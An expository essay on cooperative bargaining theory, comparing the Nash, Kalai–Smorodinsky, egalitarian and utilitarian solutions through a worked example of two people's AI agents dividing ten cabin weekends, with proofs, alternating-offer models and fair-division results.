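# Which bargaining solution AI agents should use when they negotiate for people

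## The bargaining problem when payoffs cannot be transferred

In economics, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties can both gain by agreeing but want different agreements. A buyer and a seller may disagree over a price, for example, or a union and an employer over a wage. The modern theory dates from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Economists have since developed several competing rules for sharing the gain, mostly with people, firms and states in mind. Software now does some of the negotiating. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents as autonomous systems that pursue goals in digital environments for human principals, and they count negotiation among the tasks such agents can perform. A principal is the person or organisation an agent negotiates for.

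Many of the negotiations people might hand to an AI agent cannot be settled with money. Two assistants scheduling a meeting across distant time zones have to decide who gives up an evening, and colleagues do not ordinarily pay each other for a convenient slot. Research groups that share a microscope divide hours, and separated parents divide school holidays. Barter is another example. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and told the company's AI model Claude in a short chat what they like to read. A Claude-powered agent then haggled on each employee's behalf with other people's agents. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, agents posted listings and exchanged offers and counteroffers. Agents in that kind of market can adjust a price by small amounts to reach a deal, but agents swapping books cannot trade part of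 a book.

In each case the agent has to decide what to propose, what to accept and when to walk away. The principal's preferences don't fully settle these decisions. Suppose twenty different timetables would each leave both sides better off than no timetable. The principal's preferences rank the twenty, but the other side's may rank them in nearly the opposite order, and the agents still need a way to choose one. An agent with no stated principle for choosing still ends up with some division of the gains. If it takes the first tolerable offer, it in effect lets its counterpart decide that division.

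### A cabin for ten weekends

Ana and Ben share a holiday cabin for ten weekends. Each weekend is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Ben can use at most eight of them, and neither may use the cabin without the other's agreement. Each has an agent to negotiate how the weekends are divided.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes how a theorist models a dispute like this mathematically. The theorist lists the possible agreements, works out what happens if there is none, finds how much each party values each outcome, and represents the situation in terms of those values. The values are utilities, numbers that show how much a person values an outcome or a gamble over outcomes. If Ben gets *b* weekends and Ana gets the others, Ana's utility is 2(10 − *b*) and Ben's is *b*.

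The *feasible set*, S, contains every pair of utilities (u₁, u₂) that some possible agreement would give the two parties. With Ana as party 1 and Ben as party 2, five weekends each gives (10, 5). The agents could also leave weekends empty, so S includes pairs that are worse for both, such as (6, 3). On a graph, S is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (20, 0), (4, 8) and (0, 8).

The *disagreement point*, d = (d₁, d₂), gives the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. For the cabin it is (0, 0). Kıbrıs stresses that any agreement needs the consent of both parties, while either one alone can bring about d by refusing.

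An agreement is *Pareto-efficient* when no other agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off. In symbols, (u₁, u₂) is efficient if S contains no different pair (v₁, v₂) with v₁ ≥ u₁ and v₂ ≥ u₂. The efficient agreements form the *Pareto frontier*. For Ana and Ben, the frontier is the line from (20, 0) to (4, 8), on which u₁ + 2u₂ = 20. No weekend goes unused at any point on the frontier, and Ben has at most eight weekends.

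The *ideal point*, a = (a₁, a₂), combines the most each party could get in any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. Ana could get at most all ten weekends, worth 20 to her, and Ben could get at most eight, worth 8 to him. So a = (20, 8), which lies well outside S because it would require eighteen weekends and there are only ten.

Finally, a *bargaining solution* is a rule F that picks one outcome, F(S, d), for every feasible set S and disagreement point d. Many such rules exist, and they can pick different outcomes for the same S and d.

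Two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem, even if they differ in other ways, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected to this. Suppose Ana spent last summer repairing the cabin roof. The repair affects the outcome only if it changes what is feasible or what happens without a deal. Ana may think it matters regardless, in which case an agent that represents her but reduces the dispute to S and d overrides her judgment.

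### What the numbers mean

Nash followed John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in deriving utilities from choices between gambles, so a utility of 10 does not mean ten units of pleasure. Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting five weekends for certain and tossing a coin for all ten or none. Her utility for five weekends must then be halfway between her utilities for none and for ten. If none is set at 0 and ten at 20, five is 10. More comparisons of the same kind give the other values.

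The 0 and the 20 were arbitrary choices, much as the freezing point of water can be 0 (Celsius) or 32 (Fahrenheit). If u represents someone's preferences, so does cu + k, for any number k and any positive c. Nash set the disagreement outcome at zero for both parties, which fixes the zero point of each scale but leaves the unit arbitrary.

Suppose Ana's agent measures in units twice as large, so that each weekend counts as 1 instead of 2. Ana's preferences have not changed. Some bargaining solutions still divide the weekends the same way, a property called scale invariance. Others divide them differently, and these depend on an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. For these solutions, "2 to Ana and 1 to Ben" must mean that a weekend matters twice as much to Ana as to Ben, which the cabin example assumes.

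Because utilities are measured by a person's choices among gambles, they also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the tariff rate t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods. Suppose the Union's utility is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get zero if talks fail. The product of the two gains is then largest at a rate of 1/2. If the country is instead averse to risk, with utility √t, the product is largest at 1/3, even though the country still prefers a higher rate to a lower one. An agent could therefore rank every outcome as its principal would and still choose the wrong bargain because it misjudged the principal's attitude to risk.

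Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, but an AI agent starts with only an estimate of its own principal's tastes.

### Coin tosses and turns

Some rules call for fractions of a weekend, even though weekends can't be divided. Theorists deal with this by assuming that S is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S also lies in S. The assumption is justified if the parties can agree to lotteries. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple is choosing between the park and the movies on Sunday, and each partner prefers a different one. The two options are two points on the graph, with no option between them. If the couple can agree to toss a coin, each partner's utility is the average of the two outcomes, and a weighted coin reaches any other point on the line between them. Nash explicitly allowed a "fair bargain"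 of this type, in which only one party benefits and chance decides which.

When the same question recurs, people can take turns instead of flipping a coin. Alternating Sundays gives the same average result as the coin, provided each Sunday is worth the same as the last. At the cabin, a share of 4⁴⁄₉ weekends per summer could mean four guaranteed weekends and a four-in-nine chance of a fifth, or, over nine summers, five weekends in four of the summers and four weekends in each of the others.

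Lotteries and turn-taking both have drawbacks that a diagram of the feasible set does not show. A lottery treats the parties equally only until someone draws the result, and the loser then has to honour it. Turn-taking requires a lasting relationship. If a principal would resent a lottery and cannot count on getting a later turn, the feasible set has gaps, and an agreement with exactly equal shares may not exist.

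### What money would change

Suppose Ana and Ben could pay each other and a unit of utility were worth €100 to both. Each weekend is worth 2 units to Ana and 1 to Ben, so the best plan would be for Ana to take all ten, for a total of 20, and compensate Ben. If she paid him €1,000, each would be 10 units better off than with no deal.

The feasible set has grown into a triangle containing every split of a total of up to 20, and the ideal point has moved to (20, 20). Most of the disagreement between bargaining solutions disappears with that change. Maximizing the product of gains, equalizing gains, and giving each party an equal fraction of its greatest possible gain all lead to (10, 10). The largest sum is 20 however the parties divide it. The agents have two separate jobs, to make the total as large as possible and then to divide it. Nash reached the same conclusion for bargainers with a common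 currency, with each getting the same money profit.

In Nash's example of bargaining without money, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, which leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. Weiß and Helmedag (2007), in *From Bilateral Barter to Money Exchange*, noticed that Bill gives away the ball even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which is a higher total (18 against 17) but a lower product (56 against 60). The ball transfers gains from Bill to Jack, as money would, but Jack gains only half of what Bill loses. With money, Bill could keep the ball and they could split the total gain of 18 equally, 9 each.

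Before Bill and Jack can use money, they have *non-transferable utility*, meaning that no payment can move value one-for-one between them. Value can still move, but only at the rate the goods allow, which is two for one at the cabin. The two jobs therefore cannot be done separately, because choosing how to divide the weekends also determines the total value.

Allowing payments in money does not settle every dispute, as Weiß and Helmedag also show. Bill gets 12 from barter and only 9 from the equal split, so he has reason to refuse money. If the two fall back on the barter deal when talks about money fail, they have only one extra unit to share, and the gains come to 12.5 for Bill and 5.5 for the other party. The equal split therefore requires them to agree beforehand on what happens if there is no deal.

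For agents negotiating on people's behalf, the obstacle is usually that payment is unavailable or unwelcome. An employer may forbid staff to buy meeting slots from one another, a friend may be insulted by the offer, or the principal may not have authorised the agent to spend money. Even when payment is possible, it may not make utility transferable. Nash's shortcut works only if each extra euro is worth about the same to its owner across the range of sums involved, which is a poor assumption for someone short of money. Ana and Ben make no payments.

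### Five answers

The main candidate rules now come apart.

| Bargaining solution | What it selects | Ben's weekends (*b*) | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | efficient point where (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | about 4.4 | about 11.1 | about 4.4 |
| Egalitarian | efficient point where u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂ | about 6.7 | about 6.7 | about 6.7 |
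| Plain utilitarian | largest sum u₁ + u₂ | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Relative utilitarian | largest sum of (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The Nash solution maximizes the product 2(10 − *b*) × *b*, which is 50 when Ben has five weekends and 48 when he has four or six. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. Setting 2(10 − *b*)/20 equal to *b*/8 yields *b* = 40/9, and each party gets five-ninths of its greatest possible gain. The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, so 2(10 − *b*) = *b* and *b* = 20/3.

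The two utilitarian rules select opposite ends of the frontier. The plain sum is 20 − *b*, which shrinks with every weekend Ben receives, so he receives none. The relative version first rescales each party's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the ideal. Because Ben can use only eight weekends, each one is an eighth of his range but a tenth of Ana's. The sum is then 1 + *b*/40, which grows with every weekend Ben receives, so he receives all eight.

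Changing Ana's unit so that a weekend counts as 1 does not change the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or relative utilitarian solutions. Ben's egalitarian share drops from about 6.7 weekends to 5. The plain utilitarian total becomes 10 for every split that uses every weekend, so that rule no longer favours any of these splits.

All five outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and they run from one end of the frontier to the other. An instruction to "find an efficient deal" would not help either agent choose among them.

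### What job the rule does

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read a bargaining solution. Nash meant his solution to describe where rational bargainers will end up, so it should be judged by how well it fits real negotiations. Others read a solution as a prescription, like an arbitrator's award, which should be judged by how well it helps people reach desirable agreements. A prescription for AI agents could take effect in three places.

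One agent can use a rule privately, as a target. Ben's agent might aim for the egalitarian 6.7 weekends, open higher and settle for less if it must. Ana's agent doesn't have to use the same rule. If it holds out for the 5.6 or so weekends that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ana, the two claims add up to more than twelve weekends when only ten are available, and if neither agent gives way, the cabin stands empty. A target should be judged by how well the principal does against the counterparts the agent actually meets.

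Both agents can instead adopt the same rule before they start. They then haggle over facts rather than over the weekends themselves, such as whether Ben can really use only eight weekends and whether the cabin would really stay locked if talks failed. The answers affect the outcome, so each side has a motive to slant them. The rule also has to be acceptable to both principals, whereas a private target has to satisfy only one.

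A mediator, such as a scheduling service or trading platform, can also run the formula. It would collect preferences from both sides, compute the outcome and return it, so the agents would do little except report preferences. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) considers mechanisms at the platform level, including auctions meant to allocate resources fairly among agents and resolve their conflicting preferences. Whoever runs the platform then chooses the rule for every pair of users, including those who have never heard of it. The operator also has to specify an exact disagreement point and, for some rules, a common scale of utility, both of which two agents haggling directly can leave vague.

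## The case for the Nash solution

Nash started with four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the rule that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) meets them all. Anyone who objects to this rule therefore has to say which condition they would give up.

### Four conditions

Theorists call such conditions axioms. The *efficiency* axiom excludes any agreement that the parties could improve on together. It is nearly redundant because, according to *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Nash's result still holds when an axiom of individual rationality replaces it. That axiom requires only that each party do at least as well as it would with no deal.

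*Symmetry* requires the solution to give the parties equal gains when they are interchangeable, meaning that the graph of the feasible set looks the same after they swap places. Nash meant this requirement to express equal bargaining skill.

The Nash solution satisfies *scale invariance*, which means that the division stays the same if either person's utility is measured in different units. This suits two agents that have no common scale for comparing people's preferences, because neither has to judge, for example, whose weekend matters more.

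*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the requirement that if two parties would settle on agreement x, they should still settle on x after discovering that some of the options they passed over were never available. Nash reasoned that parties who would choose x anyway should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue those options, because they would give up nothing they expected to get.

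### From the conditions to the product

In the cabin example, the product of gains, 20*b* − 2*b*², is largest at *b* = 5, where the utilities are (10, 5). The proof shows that the four conditions lead to the same point.

The first step is to rescale the utilities. Scale invariance allows Ana's agent to measure gains in units of ten and Ben's agent in units of five, so (10, 5) becomes (1, 1). If x and y are the new utilities, the frontier u₁ + 2u₂ = 20 becomes x + y = 2.

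In any convex problem rescaled this way, no feasible point lies beyond the line x + y = 2. Suppose one did, at (1 + p, 1 + q) with p + q greater than zero. By convexity, the point a small fraction t of the way there from (1, 1) would also be feasible. The product of its coordinates would be (1 + tp)(1 + tq) = 1 + t(p + q) + t²pq. For a small enough t, the term t(p + q) outweighs t²pq, so the product exceeds 1. But (1, 1) has the largest product of any feasible point, so no feasible point can lie beyond the line.

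The last step uses the other three conditions. Take the whole triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It is symmetric, so its solution gives equal gains, and efficiency puts that solution on the line x + y = 2, at (1, 1). The real feasible set fits inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is the solution of the real problem too. Undoing the rescaling gives (10, 5), or five weekends each. (Nash drew a large square instead of a triangle, which also covers problems where some agreements leave a party worse off than no deal.)

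The triangle is the problem Ana and Ben would face if Ben could use all ten weekends. His limit of eight cuts off one corner, but the solution lies outside that corner, so the limit does not change it. The product is only 32 when Ben has eight weekends, and it would fall to 18 if he could use nine and received them. A limit of six would not change the solution either. If the limit were below five, Ben would get as many weekends as he could use.

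Maximizing the product of the two parties' gains means finding the split at which raising one party's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%. When Ben and Ana each get five weekends, moving a twentieth of a weekend from one to the other changes each person's gain by 1%. If Ben had four weekends and Ana six, giving Ben 1% more would take only about 0.7% from Ana, so the product would rise.

Kıbrıs shows that giving up symmetry and keeping the other three conditions leaves a family of *weighted* Nash solutions, which maximise (u₁ − d₁)ᵖ(u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ, where p is a weight between 0 and 1. If p = 0.6 for Ana, she gets six weekends and Ben gets four. Theorists call the weights bargaining powers. Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré (2000), in *Scientific Approaches and Techniques for Negotiation*, point out that the weights cannot represent skill, because the theory already assumes perfectly rational bargainers.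 They might represent the market positions of two companies. Whoever sets the weights for a pair of AI agents needs to justify them on similar grounds.

### Taking turns to make offers

The axioms may persuade a mediator, but they give Ben's agent less reason to stop at five weekends if it thinks it can get six. A second argument, which derives the Nash solution from self-interested haggling, applies directly to that agent.

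The case for the Nash solution starts from a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. Two players divide a surplus of 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer a round later. They can go on for ever, but each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose the player whose turn it is to propose can expect a share x. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The responder will therefore accept δx and nothing less. The proposer offers exactly that and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

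x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 the proposer keeps about 53%, and with δ = 0.99 about 50.3%. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the split becomes equal. Rubinstein proved that these splits are the only possible outcomes if neither player believes threats that the other would not want to carry out.

To get from an equal split of a fixed sum to the Nash solution for the cabin, we have to allow for a weekend being worth different amounts to the two parties. Suppose Ana's agent proposes utilities (u₁, u₂) for Ana and Ben, and Ben's agent proposes (v₁, v₂). Each offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal, so u₂ = δv₂ and v₁ = δu₁, where δ is the discount factor. The two proposals therefore always have the same product, since u₁u₂ = δu₁v₂ = v₁v₂. With δ = 0.9, Ana's agent offers Ben about 4.7 weekends and Ben's agent claims about 5.3 for him, and both products are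 about 49.9. As delays shrink, both proposals converge on the division between them that has the largest product, which gives Ben five weekends.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two bargaining models with different motives to settle. In the first, the parties dislike waiting; in the second, they don't mind waiting, but talks may break down after any refusal. The outcome of each model approaches the Nash solution as the motive to settle becomes negligible, provided the modeller chooses the right utilities and disagreement point for that model.

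If the players differ in patience, the more patient one does better. The first proposer's share of a fixed surplus becomes (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) (Crawford 2013, *Behavioural Economics*). When offers follow one another quickly, the first player's share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ is each player's rate of impatience per unit of time, and with a curved frontier the outcome maximises a weighted product with weights in the same ratio. If Ben is three times as impatient as Ana, he gets a quarter of the ten weekends, or 2.5. An agent that reveals its principal's deadline may therefore get the principal a worse deal.

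Other models of haggling lead to the same solution. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes one built on a principle that Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Suppose Ana's agent offers Ben four weekends while Ben's agent asks for seven. Holding out could gain Ana 6 units if Ben gives way and lose her 6 if talks collapse. It could gain Ben 3 and lose him 4. Ben has the weaker reason to hold out, so his agent makes the next concession. The side with the weaker reason always has the proposal with the smaller product (here 42 against 48), and the concessions stop when neither side can make a proposal with a larger product.

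Nash proposed another model in 1953. Both sides make a single demand at the same time and get nothing if the demands are incompatible. Any efficient split can be an equilibrium of this game. If Ana demands seven weekends and Ben three, neither gains by changing their demand. Nash then made both players slightly unsure which demands are compatible, so that asking for a little more slightly raises the risk of no deal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria in which the players have a real chance of agreeing converge on the Nash solution.

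These arguments depend on details of the game. Suppose each round costs a player a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the player's share. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that the player with the lower cost then takes the whole surplus when moving first, and nearly all of it when moving second. Software agents that pay a flat fee for each message may be closer to this case than to Rubinstein's.

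The strategic case is also weaker with three players, because any division can be an equilibrium if they take turns and are moderately patient. Kultti and Vartiainen recover the Nash solution for any number of players in *Von Neumann Morgenstern stable sets, discounting, and Nash bargaining*, but they replace the turn-taking game with a more abstract notion of stability. The strategic case is therefore strongest for two agents that make rapid offers, lose value in proportion to delay and can adjust the split in small steps.

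### Sharing out whole objects

Researchers in fair division also arrive at the product, by studying how to allocate goods that can't be split, such as course seats, housing units or offices. Usually nobody owns the goods beforehand, so the disagreement point is zero for everyone. The *maximum Nash welfare* rule selects the allocation with the largest product of utilities.

Envy is their usual test of fairness. Ben envies Ana if he would rather have her bundle than his own. Some envy may be unavoidable when objects can't be divided, since two people cannot share one prize item. A weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one good*, allows Ben to envy Ana only if removing a single good from her bundle would end his envy. In the notation of *Position Fair Mechanisms Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024), person a either does not envy person a′, or a′ holds some good g such that u_a(A_a) ≥ u_a(A_a′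 without g), where A_a is the bundle that a receives.

Suppose Ana and Ben also divide three holiday weekends. Ana values Easter at 7, midsummer at 3 and New Year at 2, and Ben values them at 8, 2 and 4. Giving Ana Easter and Ben the other two yields the largest product, 7 × 6 = 42. Ben envies Ana because Easter is worth 8 to him and his two weekends are worth only 6, but he would not envy her if Easter were removed from her share.

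*A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) credits Caragiannis and colleagues with proving in 2019 that the rule always passes this test and is always efficient. The argument is short for two people. Let A be Ana's bundle, B be Ben's, and v be the value Ben puts on things. Let g be the good in A that gives Ana the least value per unit of value it would give Ben. Then g's share of A's value is no larger for Ana than for Ben, for whom it is v(g)/v(A). Since the product is already as large as possible, giving g to Ben cannot increase it, so g's share for Ana must be at least v(g)/(v(B) + v(g)). Together, these bounds give v(A) ≤ v(B) + v(g), which means Ben values A without g no more than his own bundle.

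The plain utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee this. It gives Ana all ten ordinary weekends at the cabin, and Ben would still envy her if she lost one of them.

The 2022 paper also proved that maximum Nash welfare is the only rule that meets the standard among those that apply some function to each person's utility and maximise the sum. Using a logarithm gives the Nash product, and leaving the utilities as they are gives the utilitarian sum. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) extends the result to every *welfarist* rule, meaning any rule that maximises some function of everyone's utilities, whether or not the function is a sum. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that maximum Nash welfare is still the only welfarist rule that always meets the standard when it is loosened to permit removing two goods, or any other fixed number.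 The same holds for a standard based on proportional shares instead of envy.

This is strong support for the product, because it does not use Nash's independence condition. But the guarantee assumes additive utilities, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, which isn't always true. Two adjacent hours on a microscope may be worth more than two separate ones, and Ben's ninth weekend is worth nothing to him. *On Fair Division for Indivisible Items* (Chaudhury, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) allows for limits like Ben's, but its algorithm finds an allocation that only approximately meets the envy standard. The guarantee also fits a shared stock of goods better than a book swap, where each person arrives with a book and can keep it.

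Finding the division with the highest product can be slow when there are many goods and people. *Computing Pareto-Optimal and Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2022) cites a proof by Euiwoong Lee that the problem is APX-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. An algorithm by Chaudhury and colleagues comes within a factor of about 1.445 of the optimum, measured by the geometric mean of utilities. Two assistants comparing twenty meeting slots don't have this problem, since a computer can check every option.

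### When only a few contracts exist

Nash's proof used convexity twice, once to draw the separating line and once to ensure that only one point has the largest product. A finite list of contracts guarantees neither unless the parties can use lotteries or take turns. Suppose Ana and Ben had nine whole weekends to divide. Giving Ben four produces a product of 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, and giving him five produces 2 × 4 × 5 = 40. The two divisions tie under the Nash formula, but Ana prefers the first and Ben prefers the second.

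Sometimes no rule can satisfy the axioms. If the only contracts on offer give utilities of (2, 1) and (1, 2), with (0, 0) for no deal, the problem is symmetric. The symmetry axiom therefore requires equal gains, but the only outcome with equal gains is no deal, which is inefficient. A coin toss between the two contracts would resolve this, but an agent may not have permission to gamble on its principal's behalf.

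The argument from haggling has a similar gap, because faster offers bring the outcome closer to the Nash solution only if the thing being divided is finely divisible. Suppose the ten weekends can be divided only into whole ones, and both agents expect Ana to get seven and Ben three. With δ = 0.99, Ana's agent should refuse an offer of six, because seven in the next round is worth 6.93 now. Ben's agent should refuse two for the same reason. The expectation sustains itself, and so would an expectation of five and five or of eight and two. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give the same example with a dollar divisible only into cents, where any split can be an equilibrium once δ exceeds 0.99. They think that in practice people usually divide the prize more finely than they measure the cost of delay. The opposite seems more likely for software that trades offers within seconds over a handful of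 time slots.

Dave de Jonge, a researcher in automated negotiation, proposes a different solution for such cases in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces*. In 2020, he and Zhang had modelled the problem as a "concession game", in which each agent chooses how far to concede. The game usually has several equilibria, so they still needed a way to select one. De Jonge's later solution assumes that an agent will take each side of the same negotiation equally often. The agent then wants the equilibrium that gives it the highest average utility over both roles, which in most cases is the contract with the largest sum of utilities instead of the largest product.

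Suppose one contract gives the two sides utilities of 10 and 2, and another gives each side 5. The Nash solution selects the second because the product of its utilities is higher, 25 against 20. But an agent that takes each side half the time averages 6 from the first contract and only 5 from the second. This argument for maximising the sum works for a trader who buys one day and sells the next. It works less well for an agent that serves different people, because Ana's good luck in one role does not compensate Ben for a bad result in the other. The sum also depends on the units in which the agents measure utility, so de Jonge's solution loses the scale invariance that made the Nash solution attractive to agents without a common unit.

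### Objections and replies

Critics attack the independence condition more than any other. Suppose Ben can use only five weekends. The Nash solution still gives him five, just as it would if he could use all ten. He now gets everything he could want from the cabin, while Ana gets half of what she could want. Crawford comments that the condition is natural for one person's choices but less compelling for bargaining. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a monotonicity condition about what should happen when a party's possibilities improve.

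Defenders can reply that haggling produces independence without anyone assuming it. In the turn-taking game, the agents proposed 4.7 and 5.3 weekends, and the calculation did not use Ben's limit of eight. Defenders can add that the condition saves the agents from arguing about whether Ben could really use eight weekends or only seven, because the answer would not change the deal. These replies are convincing if the question is what self-interested agents will do, but weaker if Ana and Ben want a standard of fairness, since they may think it matters that one side got everything it wanted.

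Scale invariance also has a drawback. If each weekend came to mean a hundred times as much to Ana, because the cabin was the only place she could see her children, Ben would still get five weekends. Experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators, which Crawford reviews, suggest that people compare stakes when they can. Pairs of subjects divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a 1% chance of winning a personal prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. The Nash solution is 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes.

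Subjects who knew only their own prize almost always agreed on 50 tickets each. When both knew both prizes, the subject with the smaller prize often asked for more tickets and got them. On average, that subject got about halfway between 50 tickets and the 80 needed to equalize expected winnings. Between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the experiment and what subjects knew, although neither Nash's theory nor Rubinstein's predicts any failures. The experiments count against the Nash solution as a description of how people bargain when they know each other's stakes. For agents whose principals keep their stakes private, the 50–50 result is mildly encouraging.

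The remaining objection is that a party with poor alternatives gets a poor deal. Suppose that if talks fail, Ana can spend the summer in a rented hut worth 6 to her, while Ben has nowhere else to go. Moving the disagreement point to (6, 0) changes the product to (14 − 2*b*) × *b*, which peaks at *b* = 3.5. Ben gets one and a half fewer weekends than he would if Ana didn't have the hut as an alternative, even though they reach a deal and nobody uses it.

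The turn-taking model provides a partial answer. Ana expects 10 from staying in the talks, so her threat to leave for a hut worth 6 is not credible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that in this model an outside option changes the outcome only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining. If the hut is worth 6, Ben still gets five weekends. If it is worth 12, Ben's agent has to match it and Ben gets four, whereas treating the hut as the disagreement point would leave him with only two. The disagreement point should therefore be what the parties have while talks continue. But if an outside event could end the talks and send Ana to the hut, the hut does belong in the disagreement point, and Ben gets 3.5 weekends when it is worth 6.

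An agent's designer therefore has to know which situation applies, and small changes in the procedure can change the answer. The same survey describes a model by Avner Shaked of markets where traders quickly make binding deals by telephone. A trader can present an offer as final and leave if the other refuses. This threat is credible in only some of the model's equilibria. Negotiations between software agents may resemble those calls more than they resemble face-to-face meetings.

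The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions have the same problem. With the disagreement point at (6, 0), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives Ben 3.5 weekends, down from about 4.4, and the egalitarian solution gives him about 4.7, down from about 6.7.

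## The case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Under the Nash solution, a party can lose out when its possibilities improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky raised this objection in 1975 with an example, scaled up here to avoid decimals. Ana's and Ben's agents can choose among three contracts, worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75) to Ana and Ben, or use a lottery between them. Failing to agree is worth (0, 0). The Nash solution is (75, 75).

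A fourth contract then becomes available, worth (100, 70). For any positive utility Ana gets, Ben can now get more than before. If Ana gets 75, for example, a lottery between the new contract and Ben's favourite gives Ben 77.5. But the new contract has the largest product, 7,000 against 5,625, so the Nash solution selects it and Ben's utility falls from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky thought Ben had good reason to demand more than before. Their solution gives both parties about 76.9.

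The complaint is less convincing if the same numbers describe a change of tastes. *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (Deng, 2014) restates the example with two goods, say a cabin and a boat. At first Ana values the cabin at 75 and the boat at 25, while Ben values the cabin at 25 and the boat at 75. In the second problem Ana values the cabin at 100 and the boat at 0, while Ben values the cabin at 30 and the boat at 70. The Nash solution gives Ana the cabin and Ben the boat in both problems. Ben's utility falls only because he cares less about the boat, and it is harder to see why Ana should compensate him for that.

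### Monotonicity and the line to the ideal point

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other three conditions and replaced independence with *individual monotonicity*. This condition requires that if the feasible set grows from S to T but the most Ana could get stays the same, Ben gets at least as much in T as in S. The same must hold with the parties swapped. In symbols, if S ⊆ T and a₁(S, d) = a₁(T, d), then F₂(S, d) ≤ F₂(T, d). The Nash solution violates this condition because adding the fourth contract lowered Ben's payoff while Ana's best possible result stayed at 100.

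For two parties, only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Its outcome is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. For the cabin, the line runs from (0, 0) to (20, 8) and meets the frontier at about (11.1, 4.4), so Ben again gets about 4.4 weekends.

Kıbrıs gives a short proof that no other rule satisfies all the axioms. Rescale the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The line between them now leaves the feasible set at some point (k, k), which for the cabin is (5/9, 5/9). Take the smaller problem with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select (k, k). The full feasible set contains this smaller one and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each party must get at least k in the full problem too. Since (k, k) is efficient there, neither can get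 more.

Ben now gets fewer weekends because of his limit. If he can use at most *L* weekends, the two fractions are equal when (10 − *b*)/10 = *b*/*L*, which gives *b* = 10*L*/(10 + *L*).

| Most weekends Ben can use | Ben's weekends, Nash | Ben's weekends, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Fraction of best possible gain for each party, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 4.4 | 56% |
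| 6 | 5 | 3.75 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 83% |

With no limit, the feasible set is a triangle, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* points out that all *standard* solutions give each party at least half of its best result on a triangle, so they must agree there. With a limit of eight, five weekends would be 62.5% of Ben's best result, while Ana would get only 50% of hers. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution closes that gap by moving about half a weekend to Ana.

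Whether this is fair depends on why Ben has a limit. If he simply doesn't want more than eight weekends, Ana can reasonably say he is easier to satisfy. If he works every other weekend, he can reply that his job doesn't stop him from using five weekends, so it shouldn't reduce his share. His agent also has a motive to exaggerate how many weekends he can use. If his real limit were seven, reporting eight would raise his share from 4.1 to 4.4.

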